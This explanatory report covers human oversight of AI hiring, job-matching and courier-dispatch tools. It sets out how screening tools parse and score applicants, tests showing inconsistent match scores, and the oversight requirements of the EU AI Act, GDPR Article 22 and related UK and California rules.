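# Human oversight of AI hiring and matching tools: legal requirements, logs, explanations and the evidence on catching errors

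## Hiring and matching tools, and where a human reviewer fits in

A screening tool is software that scores, ranks, filters or matches people for a job, a shift or a service. Employers use these tools to sort applications, public job centres to match jobseekers with vacancies, and delivery platforms to assign orders to couriers. In Europe, 63% of public employment services report using AI to profile jobseekers or match them with jobs, according to The Brussels Times' *Rise in digital tools reshapes jobseeker services as EU labour markets evolve* (2026). The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired* (2026). According to the ICO's *Key findings*, these employers used the tools mainly for jobs that attract very many applicants and for graduate or early-career roles,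 where CVs give recruiters little information.

Most of them regarded the tool as an aid and said that a hiring manager made the decision. That manager is the reviewer, who sees the tool's output and can accept or change it. Human oversight is the wider term for arrangements by which people monitor a tool, judge its outputs and can set them aside. The EU AI Act has rules on human oversight. How much reviewers can do depends heavily on what has happened to an application before they see it.

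### From CV to shortlist

When an applicant uploads a CV, the tool first parses it, turning the document into database fields. *Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the system used by the Chinese technology group Alibaba. It converts the file to PDF, extracts the text, runs character recognition on any images and works out the order in which a person would read the blocks on the page. A language model then fills in the applicant's contact details, each past job with its dates, and each degree. Reading order is hard to determine because about 20% of CVs have multi-column layouts, and software that reads straight across the columns can put sidebar text in the middle of a job description.

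Next the tool compares the application with the criteria for the job. Some criteria are yes-or-no conditions, such as the right to work in the UK, and employers call the questions that test them "kill questions". The tool uses the rest to calculate a match score, a number or grade for how well the person fits the vacancy. Simple tools add up points for each criterion. Others pass the advertisement and the CV together through a model that returns a single number. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes a system of this kind at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Jobindex trained its model on the replies of candidates whom its recruiters had contacted about earlier jobs.

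The tool then ranks applicants by score, with a cut-off at either a fixed score or a fixed number of places. The recruiter sees the list on a dashboard, with the best matches at the top. The regulator, the ICO, warns in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) that applicants below the cut-off may be screened out "before a human recruiter can review" them.

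### The same steps in job centres and on delivery platforms

A job centre runs the process in the other direction, ranking vacancies for a person. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, worked with the French public employment service, France Travail, and built a simplified version of its matching rule. The rule gives each vacancy a sub-score between 0 and 1 on ten criteria and adds them up with fixed weights:

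match score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₀c₁₀

Here c is the sub-score on a criterion and w is its weight. Occupation and skills carry 0.332 each, distance 0.1, the lowest wage the jobseeker would accept 0.066, and the type and length of contract 0.003. The wrong occupation therefore takes away a third of a vacancy's possible score, while the wrong kind of contract takes away almost nothing, however much the jobseeker minds temporary work. The jobseeker or a counsellor sees the highest-scoring vacancies.

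Bied and colleagues also had a second score, from a machine-learning model trained on past hires. The vacancy ranked first by the hiring-based score ranked, on average, 2,027th by the criteria-based score. The vacancy ranked first by the criteria-based score ranked, on average, 4,403rd by the hiring-based score. Both scores are reasonable and neither was malfunctioning, but someone reading the top ten of one list would not know which vacancies were in the top ten of the other.

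Glovo, a food delivery company, explains in *Hi, this is Jarvis* that its algorithm predicts times and demand, then solves an optimisation problem to assign orders to couriers, and repeats this every few seconds in every city. Staff used to offer orders by hand. Platforms can also apply scores and cut-offs when couriers book shifts. Foodinho, Glovo's Italian business, scored its riders and gave high scorers priority for delivery slots, so riders with low scores could find none left. The Italian data protection authority fined the company in 2021, according to Inside Privacy's *Italian supervisory authority fines Foodinho over its use of performance management algorithms*. Couriers see little of how these systems work. Platforms hold vast data on their behaviour and give them minimal instructions, according to *When Data Becomes Judgment* (2026).

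### Where the human can stand

Engineers call it "human in the loop" when a person decides each case, with the tool's output as one input among several. At Jobindex, a fairly pure example, recruiters read the job advertisement, choose whether to open the recommended list, search the CV database themselves and decide whom to contact.

A person can instead watch the system run and step in when something looks wrong, an arrangement called "human on the loop". Courier dispatch mostly has to work this way, because nobody can approve an assignment every few seconds across a city. Wolt, another delivery platform, lists the continuous maintenance and updating of its algorithms under "human oversight". That is supervision of the software, and it doesn't help a courier who has just lost an order to a bad prediction.

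In the remaining position, the reviewer checks past decisions for errors, using a sample of cases or the totals for different groups. A few of the employers the ICO spoke to ran regular bias reviews like this. These reviews can find patterns that no single case would show, but they come too late for the people in the sample unless the employer reopens their applications.

Some employers also have managers or psychologists who help set the weights before hiring starts. In the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the regulator declined to count this as involvement in a decision, because it happens long before there is any applicant to decide about. (The legal tests for whether a human really decided are a subject of their own.)

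### What there is to catch

Tools go wrong in several ways, and a reviewer's chances differ from one to the next.

Parsing mistakes are the most visible. Zhu and colleagues list missed entries, wrongly extracted entries and entries made up by a language model. Their system discards any job whose employer and title do not appear in the original document. A recruiter can make the same check in a minute or two by comparing the CV with the parsed profile, but needs a reason to open the CV.

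Wrong or irrelevant criteria are harder to spot because the tool may apply them perfectly. If the weights favour matching the advertisement's wording over relevant experience, the ranking will be poor even when every score is calculated correctly. To notice this, the reviewer has to know the job well and understand what went into the score.

An unstable score changes between runs even when nothing about the candidate has changed. A reviewer who sees a single score of 5.5 cannot tell that it might have been a 7 without running the tool again.

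Bias against a group is also very hard to detect by reviewing one candidate at a time, because any single rejection may have a decent reason. Detecting it requires totals across many candidates. Kaya and Bogers used records of 58,765 jobs to show that Jobindex's recommender produced less gender-balanced lists than recruiters searching by hand. Recruiters who looked at the recommendations first and then ran their own searches produced the most balanced lists, but they chose which jobs to handle this way, so differences between the jobs may explain some of the result.

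### Privacy International's tests

The campaign group Privacy International found several of these faults in a small trial. In January and February 2026 it opened free trial accounts on two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, and it published the results that July in *Humanless Resources?*. Two staff members played the candidates, one for a Legal Officer post and one for a Technologist post. The group posted each job ten times in identical words and sent the same truthful CV to every copy (*Technical Annex*, 2026).

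Talenteria scored the same Legal Officer CV between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10, and the same Technologist CV between 1.9 and 3.3. Manatal was more consistent. It gave eight of ten Technologist applications a 28% match, but the other two got different results.

A spread of 1.73 points matters most when a cut-off falls within it. In a second round, the testers told Talenteria to reject anyone who scored below 6 and to send those between 6 and 9 to interview. Two of the identical Legal Officer applications scored below 6, while others met the cut-off. The filter also misapplied the rule. It left those two unsorted, along with a candidate who had scored 7. All the Technologist applications scored below 6, but it rejected only two, both with 2.83, and let through others with the same score.

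The testers also asked ChatGPT to write a CV for each candidate from a list of past jobs and the text of the advertisement. These CVs scored higher than the human-written ones on both platforms, even though ChatGPT had left blanks in them, such as "[Degree, subject, institution – if applicable]" where the Technologist's degree should have been. On Talenteria the best AI-written CV beat the worst human-written one by 3.67 points. That figure slightly overstates the effect because it compares extremes and so includes some random variation.

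It is also unclear what the platforms were rewarding. In its reply, Talenteria (2026) denied deliberately preferring AI-written CVs and said that a CV tailored to the job description may score better because it contains more matching terms. The test cannot rule that out, because ChatGPT was given the advertisement. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) provide better evidence of a preference for AI writing itself in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*. They took 2,245 CVs that people had written before generative AI was common, had language models produce new versions, and asked the models to choose between versions while controlling for quality. Most of the models favoured their own writing. In simulated hiring rounds, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people with human-written CVs. The models tested, including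 GPT-4o, are now old, and simple changes, such as telling the model to ignore who wrote the CV, reduced the effect.

Testers found a problem with the criteria in Talenteria's "knockout questions", which disqualify anyone who doesn't give a satisfactory answer. They asked which coding languages the candidate knew and set "Java, C++, C#, Python, Javascript" as the expected answer. The candidate named Rust, JS, C++, Python and SQL, and the tool returned one star out of four and "No match". Talenteria says the feature is for strict requirements such as a licence or a work permit, but Privacy International found no such guidance on the page where employers set up the questions.

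Two platforms and two people's CVs cannot show how common any of this is, though these were ordinary functions of products on sale. At the time, neither product let a recruiter correct a match score, though on Talenteria a recruiter could move a candidate to another folder. Talenteria has since added a way to replace the score. It says it has also moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation of models to the GPT-5 family and changed its scoring logic. It accepts that scores may vary somewhat, and points out that qualified human reviewers also weigh the same CV differently. Manatal did not respond.

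Letting recruiters change a tool's score helps only if they doubt the score. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A recruiter with this bias accepts a weak shortlist from software that they would have questioned if it came from a colleague. In a 2025 University of Washington experiment, people who chose evenly between white and non-white applicants when working alone followed a biased tool's recommendations once they saw them.

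### Rejections nobody sees

Automation bias concerns the cases a reviewer looks at. Many cases never get that far.

Suppose 1,000 people apply and the recruiter sees the top 50. The tool scrambles a good candidate's two-column CV and ranks the candidate 400th. The recruiter never opens that CV, so they can't catch the mistake, however carefully they review the top 50.

Suppose, as an invented example, that exactly 50 of the 1,000 candidates are good and the tool puts 35 of them in its top 50. Across the whole pool, the tool has made 30 mistakes, because it has shortlisted 15 weak candidates and left out 15 good ones. A perfect recruiter who reviews only the shortlist would remove all 15 weak candidates, which corrects half of the tool's mistakes. An employer that checked the recruiter's work only on the shortlist would find no errors.

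Xu and colleagues note that a weak candidate who passes the first screen takes up interview time, while a qualified one who is rejected there is lost for good. An employer will usually find out about a weak candidate at the interview, but it has no comparable way of learning that it screened out a qualified one.

This can happen without a formal cut-off. The ICO often saw signs that hiring managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates, even where the dashboard showed everyone. In one of its case studies, the tool marks candidates red, amber or green, and the manager is trained to review them all. Instead, the manager concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats those red rejections as decisions by the software alone. It stresses that its work was not an audit. Its evidence comes from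 employers who volunteered to talk, and they seem unlikely to be the worst offenders.

Employers buy these tools largely to reduce workload. One company in the ICO's findings receives around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Reading them all at two minutes each would take one person more than 330 hours, or about eight working weeks.

Surveys differ on how many employers let software reject applicants without human review. The University of Washington team cites one in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they never do this. The ICO cites another, of 1,000 UK HR and recruitment professionals, in which 37% said they had automated rejections entirely. The two surveys had different respondents, and an organisation whose managers only glance at a red label before clicking "reject" could truthfully be among the 80%.

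At Jobindex a low rank is less final, because recruiters can still search the database themselves and may find someone the recommender ranked far down. But they view an average of about 106 CVs per job, out of more than 180,000.

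## What the EU AI Act requires of human oversight

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, divides responsibility for human oversight of screening tools between the provider, which develops a tool and puts it on the market, and the deployer, usually the employer. The provider must make it possible for people to oversee the tool, and the deployer must appoint suitable people to do so. Neither duty applies yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed both to 2 December 2027.

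### Which tools are high-risk

These duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which Annex III lists by area. Point 4 of the annex deals with work. Point 4(a) covers tools for recruitment and selection, including those that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. Point 4(b) covers tools that make or inform decisions about existing workers. ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* lists promotion, dismissal, monitoring, performance evaluation and task allocation based on behaviour or personal traits. A delivery platform that offers the best shifts to high-scoring riders fits that description, but one that assigns orders purely by distance and predicted delivery time may not.

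Lawmakers reasoned in the preamble to the original Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), that AI hiring tools can affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights at work, and can carry old patterns of discrimination into new decisions.

According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a hiring tool can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it only performs a preparatory task for a later assessment. A tool can also be exempt if it only performs a narrow procedural task. The law firm Freshfields gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data, which is what a CV parser does. But a tool that profiles people is always high-risk. Under EU data protection law, profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for instance their performance at work. A match score is such an evaluation, so almost any tool that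 produces one will fall under the high-risk rules.

A parser sold on its own might still qualify for an exception. In May 2026 the Commission issued *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), which Freshfields reads as exempting only separable components that contribute nothing to the high-risk purpose. A parser that feeds a match score contributes a good deal to it, since a badly parsed CV can produce a bad score. The provider itself decides whether the exception applies. It must document its reasoning before the tool goes on sale and register the tool in an EU database, and national authorities can later ask to see the reasoning.

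### What the provider has to build in

Article 14 starts with a general duty on providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Paragraph 2, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, gives the aim as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In hiring, the right most obviously at stake is freedom from discrimination. The duty also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. The ICO has described managers who glance at red-rated applicants and reject them, so a provider would struggle to argue that this habit was unforeseeable.

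Paragraph 3 lets the provider do this by building safeguards into the tool where technically feasible, specifying safeguards for the employer to carry out, or both. For example, a provider could hide the match score until the recruiter has read the CV and recorded an opinion. It could instead write in the manual that recruiters should read the CV first, which is cheaper but works only if recruiters follow the instruction.

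Paragraph 4 then lists five things that the provider must enable the reviewer to do:

- (a) understand what the tool can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and malfunctions. A recruiter might need to know, for example, that the parser has trouble with two-column CVs.
- (b) stay aware of automation bias.
- (c) interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available. That could include knowing whether a 7 is really better than a 6.5.
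- (d) decide not to use the tool in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) interrupt the tool with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 14 requires the provider to ensure that reviewers are "enabled", "as appropriate and proportionate", to catch errors. It sets no minimum hit rate (the share of the tool's wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides). Point (b) requires even less than the other points, because it concerns only awareness of automation bias, and a recruiter can be fully aware of that bias and still follow the score.

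Point (d) matters most for an individual applicant. When Privacy International tested Manatal and Talenteria, neither product let a recruiter correct a match score. It isn't clear that this would have breached point (d), because a recruiter could still disregard the score, which is one of the options in the text. But disregarding a wrong score is a poor substitute for correcting it, because the score may still affect the ranking and any automatic filter.

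Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a result from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, but there is no such rule for hiring.

### Whom the employer has to appoint

Article 26 gives employers their own duties. Paragraph 2 requires them to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A recruiter who can see that a ranking is wrong but needs a director's permission to change it probably lacks the necessary authority.

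The meaning of "support" is less clear. It could well include time, but the Act sets no minimum time per application and no limit on a reviewer's caseload. Paragraph 3, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, lets employers organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. An employer with 10,000 applications and two recruiters could therefore argue that it has complied, at least until a court or regulator decides what "support" means.

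Employers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool and keep its logs. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the national authority. They must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk tool in the workplace, and tell candidates when such a tool helps make decisions about them.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

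Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively" but doesn't define the word. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose a definition in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a reviewer is effective if and only if four conditions hold.

**Causal power** is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. In hiring, a pseudo-option would be an override that changes the label on the recruiter's screen after the rejection email has gone out.

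**Epistemic access** means the reviewer knows enough, though not necessarily everything, about what the tool is doing, what could go wrong, and which action would help.

**Self-control** is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out. People may lack it if they are severely short of sleep, or if their work is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

**Fitting intentions** means that the reviewer wants to reduce the risks while giving suitable weight to other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees university admissions and deliberately overturns the system's high rankings of people of colour. This person could fully meet the other three conditions.

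The definition affects who is to blame for errors. Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible for an outcome. If an employer gives a recruiter 400 applications to check in an afternoon, and no recruiter could stay attentive for that long, then on this account the recruiter isn't morally responsible for the errors they miss, but the employer may be. Sterz and colleagues warn against treating this as a theory of legal liability, which varies between areas of law and legal systems.

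This analysis is conceptual, and its terms "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions are vague on purpose, because an effective reviewer of shift requests needs less of both than an effective reviewer of cancer scans. It is still a more useful checklist than Article 14(4), which Sterz and colleagues describe as a loose collection of items at very different levels of detail. Those items range from a stop button, which is specific, to understanding a system's limitations, which could mean almost anything.

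### How Article 14 measures up

The Act is strongest on causal power, meaning the overseer's ability to change the outcome. Article 14(4)(d) and (e) require working ways to override and stop the tool, and Article 26 requires that overseers have the authority to use them. However, the power to override doesn't help candidates below the cut-off if nobody opens their CVs.

The Act covers only part of the knowledge that overseers need. Points (a) and (c) of Article 14(4) cover the tool's limits and its output, and employers must choose people with competence and training. Sterz and colleagues noted that Article 14(4) never mentions the system's input, though understanding it can matter just as much. This is a serious omission for hiring. A recruiter may interpret a 30% match correctly and still reject a good candidate, because the parser misplaced half of the CV and the tool accurately scored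 the garbled version.

Sterz and colleagues think that points (d) and (e) also reflect the need for self-control. That seems generous, because a legal right to override doesn't help a reviewer who is tired or rushed, and they list exhaustion and time pressure among the things that undermine oversight. They also find it odd that the Act singles out automation bias when so many other biases and states of mind affect reviewers. The best legal basis for self-control is probably the word "support" in Article 26, if regulators read it to include enough time.

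The Act regulates what people do and has almost no requirements about their intentions. Fines give companies a reason to comply, but they don't determine what an individual recruiter wants. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an HR manager who must both prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only remedy for an unfair ranking is to interview extra people who look weaker on paper.

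Accountability can also backfire, because a reviewer who has to file a report after every override may let a doubtful score stand to avoid the extra work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on workshops, acknowledges that interface designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from doing the job badly, but suggests that more motivating and satisfying work would at least make good intentions more likely.

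### What compliance might look like

Two frameworks from 2026 try to turn these requirements into something an organisation can use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) provides a template for describing who oversees what, and fills it in for a hypothetical hiring system. The system transcribes applicants' video answers to interview questions and gives each applicant a score from 0% to 100%. Poor sound causes transcription errors, which get worse when the applicant's first language isn't English, so some people may lose points for reasons unrelated to the job.

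The example spreads oversight across three roles:

| Who | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager | Sound quality and transcription errors for each applicant, with a warning tool | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently |
| Technician | Performance and fairness figures across groups of applicants | Warn the others or stop the scoring |
| Compliance officer | Problems that the others report, to judge whether they are fairness issues | Stop the scoring and propose a fix |

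This is a better arrangement than one recruiter with a list of scores. The warning tool deals with a failure that the manager couldn't see from the score alone, and the technician can compare groups of applicants. When the researchers filled in the template, they found a risk that two designated overseers could each assume the other was dealing with a problem, and they concluded that the roles needed clearer definitions.

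The example has other weaknesses. The hiring manager answers to a group leader for filling the post successfully and quickly, which is close to the role conflict that Sterz and colleagues describe. The template also sets no error rate at which the manager must disregard the score, leaving that to training and discretion. It says that problems may go unnoticed when there are many applicants and little time.

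For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with software and compliance teams at a bank to turn the Act's technical requirements into 94 checklist items and 488 questions for providers. Their test case is a recruitment tool built on another company's language model. Forty of the questions concern Article 14. They cover, for instance, the stages at which a person oversees the process, the design choices that reduce automation bias, what happens to applications the tool has already processed when someone stops it, and whether reviewers can correct parsing errors or adjust rankings themselves.

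None of the forty covers how many wrong recommendations reviewers catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. Both 2026 frameworks are much closer to checklists. Gaube and colleagues define effectiveness as a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm. A completed template can't show that reduction, though it can show that a company has thought about the problem. Many early compliance files will probably contain that kind of evidence.

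Some providers will have trouble answering the questions. Punzi and colleagues explain that a provider that builds on someone else's language model is entitled only to fairly general documentation about it. The model's developer must give details of its training methods and design choices only to regulators. The provider can negotiate for more in a contract, but it remains legally responsible for the finished tool either way. If it doesn't know why the model ranks one CV above another, it will struggle to prepare a recruiter to spot a bad ranking.

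### Later dates and a weaker training duty

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed them by 16 months for hiring and worker-management tools. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and did not change the wording of Article 14.

Lawmakers said that keeping the old date would have raised companies' costs without good reason, because the technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their authorities. ActuIA reports that only 8 of the 27 member states had designated their authorities by March 2026. Parliament approved the text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

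The treatment of older tools may matter more than the delay. If a tool is on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only after a significant change in its design. The provider can keep selling new copies of the same version after that date. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, notes that systems for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, which would cover a high-risk tool in a public job centre. Private employers have no such deadline, so one that buys a tool in 2027 and never gets a redesigned version could use it indefinitely without having to meet the oversight requirements in Articles 14 and 26.

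These products can change quickly, as Talenteria's did after Privacy International's tests. Punzi and colleagues suggest that replacing the underlying language model, for example, might count as a "substantial modification", a related term in the Act. If regulators also treat such a replacement as a "significant" design change, many older tools will come under the rules fairly soon. Otherwise, providers will have a reason to keep their updates small.

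The Omnibus also rewrote Article 4, on AI literacy, which applies to all AI systems and has been in force since February 2025. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. Lawmakers argued that a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and placed an extra burden on smaller companies.

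ActuIA reports that two trade union bodies, the European Trade Union Confederation and industriAll Europe, criticised the move from ensuring AI literacy to merely supporting it while the text was still being negotiated. The Confederation also feared for the Act's few references to the workplace. Their criticism is fair, although the old duty only bound organisations "to their best extent". The change is worse for hiring because, until Article 26 applies, Article 4 is the only part of the Act that requires any training for the people who review a screening tool's output. An employer could plausibly satisfy the new version with a short online course.

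Data protection law continues to restrict solely automated decisions in the meantime, whatever the AI Act's timetable.

### Platform workers

Couriers and other platform workers are separately protected by the Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how their automated systems' decisions affect workers, and they must involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. If they find a high risk of discrimination, they must change the system or stop using it where necessary.

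The directive is firmer than the AI Act about the conditions reviewers need, which the Act mostly does not guarantee. It requires platforms to provide enough staff for effective oversight, which directly affects whether reviewers have time to pay attention. Those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. The directive also protects them from dismissal, discipline and other bad treatment for doing the job, so they have less to fear from disagreeing with the software.

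A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any decision that causes equivalent harm. The rule does not cover most of the decisions that affect a courier during the day. A platform can still assign each order automatically, with people reviewing the effects later.

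## Legal tests for whether a human really decided

The EU AI Act sets rules in advance for how companies must arrange human oversight. Under European data protection law and new rules in California and Colorado, a regulator or court can judge after a decision whether the person involved played a real part in it. If they didn't, the decision legally counts as automated, whatever the employer calls it, and the law either forbids it or attaches further duties to it.

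An employer that says "our recruiters make every decision" is making a legal claim. If the claim is wrong, the employer may have unlawfully rejected thousands of people without knowing it.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The Court of Justice of the EU reads the article as a ban, so an employer can break it even if no applicant objects.

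There are three exceptions. A company may make a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, put their case and contest the decision.

The contract exception can cover hiring. The 2018 guidelines on automated decisions from the Article 29 Working Party, a group of national regulators that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) later replaced, give the example of a business that receives tens of thousands of applications for a popular job. It may have no practical way to find suitable candidates unless software first removes the irrelevant applications. Such an employer can reject people automatically, but it has to tell them so and offer the safeguards. An employer that wrongly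 believes its recruiters are deciding probably won't tell applicants or offer the safeguards.

Under the guidelines, a company cannot escape Article 22 by having a clerk click "confirm", even though a literal reading of the word "solely" would allow it. The guidelines require oversight to be meaningful, not "just a token gesture", and say that someone with the authority and competence to change the decision should carry it out after considering all the relevant data. Routinely applying the software's output, with no real influence on the result, does not count as human oversight.

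The guidelines do not say how long a review should take or how often a real reviewer would disagree with the software.

### When the score is already the decision

A bank in Germany refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, supplied a poor credit score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms, withheld the details as a trade secret, and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in December 2023.

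The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led the bank to refuse a consumer loan. The Court also saw a gap in the law if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

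The SCHUFA reasoning could also apply to hiring. Suppose an assessment company scores video interviews for several employers, and one of them rejects almost everyone who scores below 60, with a manager signing each rejection. The assessment company may have made an automated decision when it issued the score, even though a manager later signed the rejection.

The ruling matters less where an employer runs the tool itself, because the employer is then responsible for both the score and the rejection. It still weakens the common defence that the software "only recommends". But the Court did not set a percentage of decisions that must follow the score to count as drawing "strongly" on it. An employer that interviews one in five of its low-scoring applicants has a better case than the German bank, but nobody yet knows how often an employer must depart from the scores.

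### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined what human reviewers had actually done in cases where Uber deactivated drivers' accounts over alleged fraud. Uber's software had flagged the drivers, but the company argued that the decisions were not automated because a specialist risk team in Kraków, Poland, had looked at the cases and confirmed them. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021.

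The appeal court rejected it. The court thought the staff's part was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The drivers had no opportunity to give their side, and Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the staff had. The court found too little evidence of real human intervention, treated the deactivations as solely automated decisions, and held that the drivers were entitled to information about how Uber had made those decisions.

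Uber lost largely because it didn't show enough evidence that its staff had investigated these cases carefully. They may have done so in some cases, but only the company could prove it. Employers are in the same position, because a rejected applicant has no way of knowing whether a recruiter opened their CV.

The point about hearing the drivers is harder to apply to hiring. A driver accused of fraud may know something that Uber doesn't, such as why a trip took a strange route, so a reviewer who never asks will miss some of the software's mistakes. Most rejected applicants face no accusation, and a recruiter who reads their CV properly may not need to contact them. The argument for contacting applicants is stronger when the rejection came from a knockout question or a parsing error, because the applicant could often clear up the problem with a short reply.

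### The €825 million fine

The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber €824,990,000, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (8 October 2026). The case concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. It began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, submitted to the French regulator. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

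The authority found that Uber had automatically suspended drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customer reviews were too low. If the low reviews continued, Uber automatically and permanently deactivated the account. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed against the fine, but no court has made a final ruling yet.

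The 2023 dispute was about staff who had confirmed the software's suspicions, but the EDPB's summary of this case mentions no staff who checked the suspensions. The fine is therefore little help in working out how much a reviewer has to do. It matters more for its size and because it covers temporary suspensions. A driver locked out for a week loses that week's Uber income even if the account is restored.

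In November 2026 the EDPB chose automated decisions in recruitment as the topic of its joint enforcement action for 2027. The action will focus on automated candidate screening tools, the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and the related right of access. National authorities join voluntarily, so some countries may not take part. The EDPB has said only that the action will start during 2027, so regulators could be asking employers how recruiters use match scores before the AI Act's oversight duties apply in December 2027.

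### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Because match scores involve profiling, a recruiter who relies heavily on one will find it harder to show that their involvement was meaningful.

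Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. UK law now generally allows solely automated decisions, as long as the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

The ICO's work on recruitment shows that the test applies to each applicant separately. In its red, amber and green case study, the manager can make real decisions about some candidates and rubber-stamp others while using the same tool. Carefully reviewing the candidates rated green does not make the decisions about those rated red count as human decisions.

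This is awkward for employers because the law mainly protects rejected applicants, and recruiters naturally spend their time on the people they might hire. An employer could have thorough interview notes for every candidate it shortlisted and no records for the 900 it rejected.

### California's three-part test

California has written down what a real human role consists of. Its rules on automated decision-making technology, made under the state's consumer privacy law, take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply when technology "substantially" replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a significant decision, such as whom to hire, without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, sets out what human involvement requires:

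- The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output.
- The reviewer must review and analyse the output and any other relevant information.
- The reviewer must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A recruiter who sees a 28% match, reads the CV carefully and rejects the applicant meets the second condition, and also the third if the recruiter could have shortlisted the applicant instead. It is less clear that the recruiter meets the first, because they may not know whether 28% is low for that job or how much the tool's scores vary. If a tool is as inconsistent as Talenteria was in Privacy International's tests, a recruiter who thinks a 7 is clearly better than a 6 may be misreading the output. An employer that trains its recruiters poorly could therefore fail the California test even if they read every CV.

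If the recruiter passes all three parts, the tool falls outside these rules. If not, the business must tell applicants about the tool before using it and give them access to information about how it was used. Normally the business must also offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision. It doesn't have to offer either if it uses the tool solely to assess someone's ability to do the job and the tool doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Many providers of screening tools would say their product qualifies for this exception.

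The rules also leave out many smaller employers. According to Zweifel-Keegan, they cover a business only if it has annual revenue of roughly $28 million or more, processes the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

The test sets no minimum time for a review. It gives a business that wants to avoid the rules a good reason to put a trained recruiter with real authority in charge, as California presumably intended, but no equally clear reason to keep that recruiter's number of applications manageable.

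### Colorado's presumption

In Colorado a tool can be covered even if a human plainly made the decision, because the test is whether the tool's output mattered.

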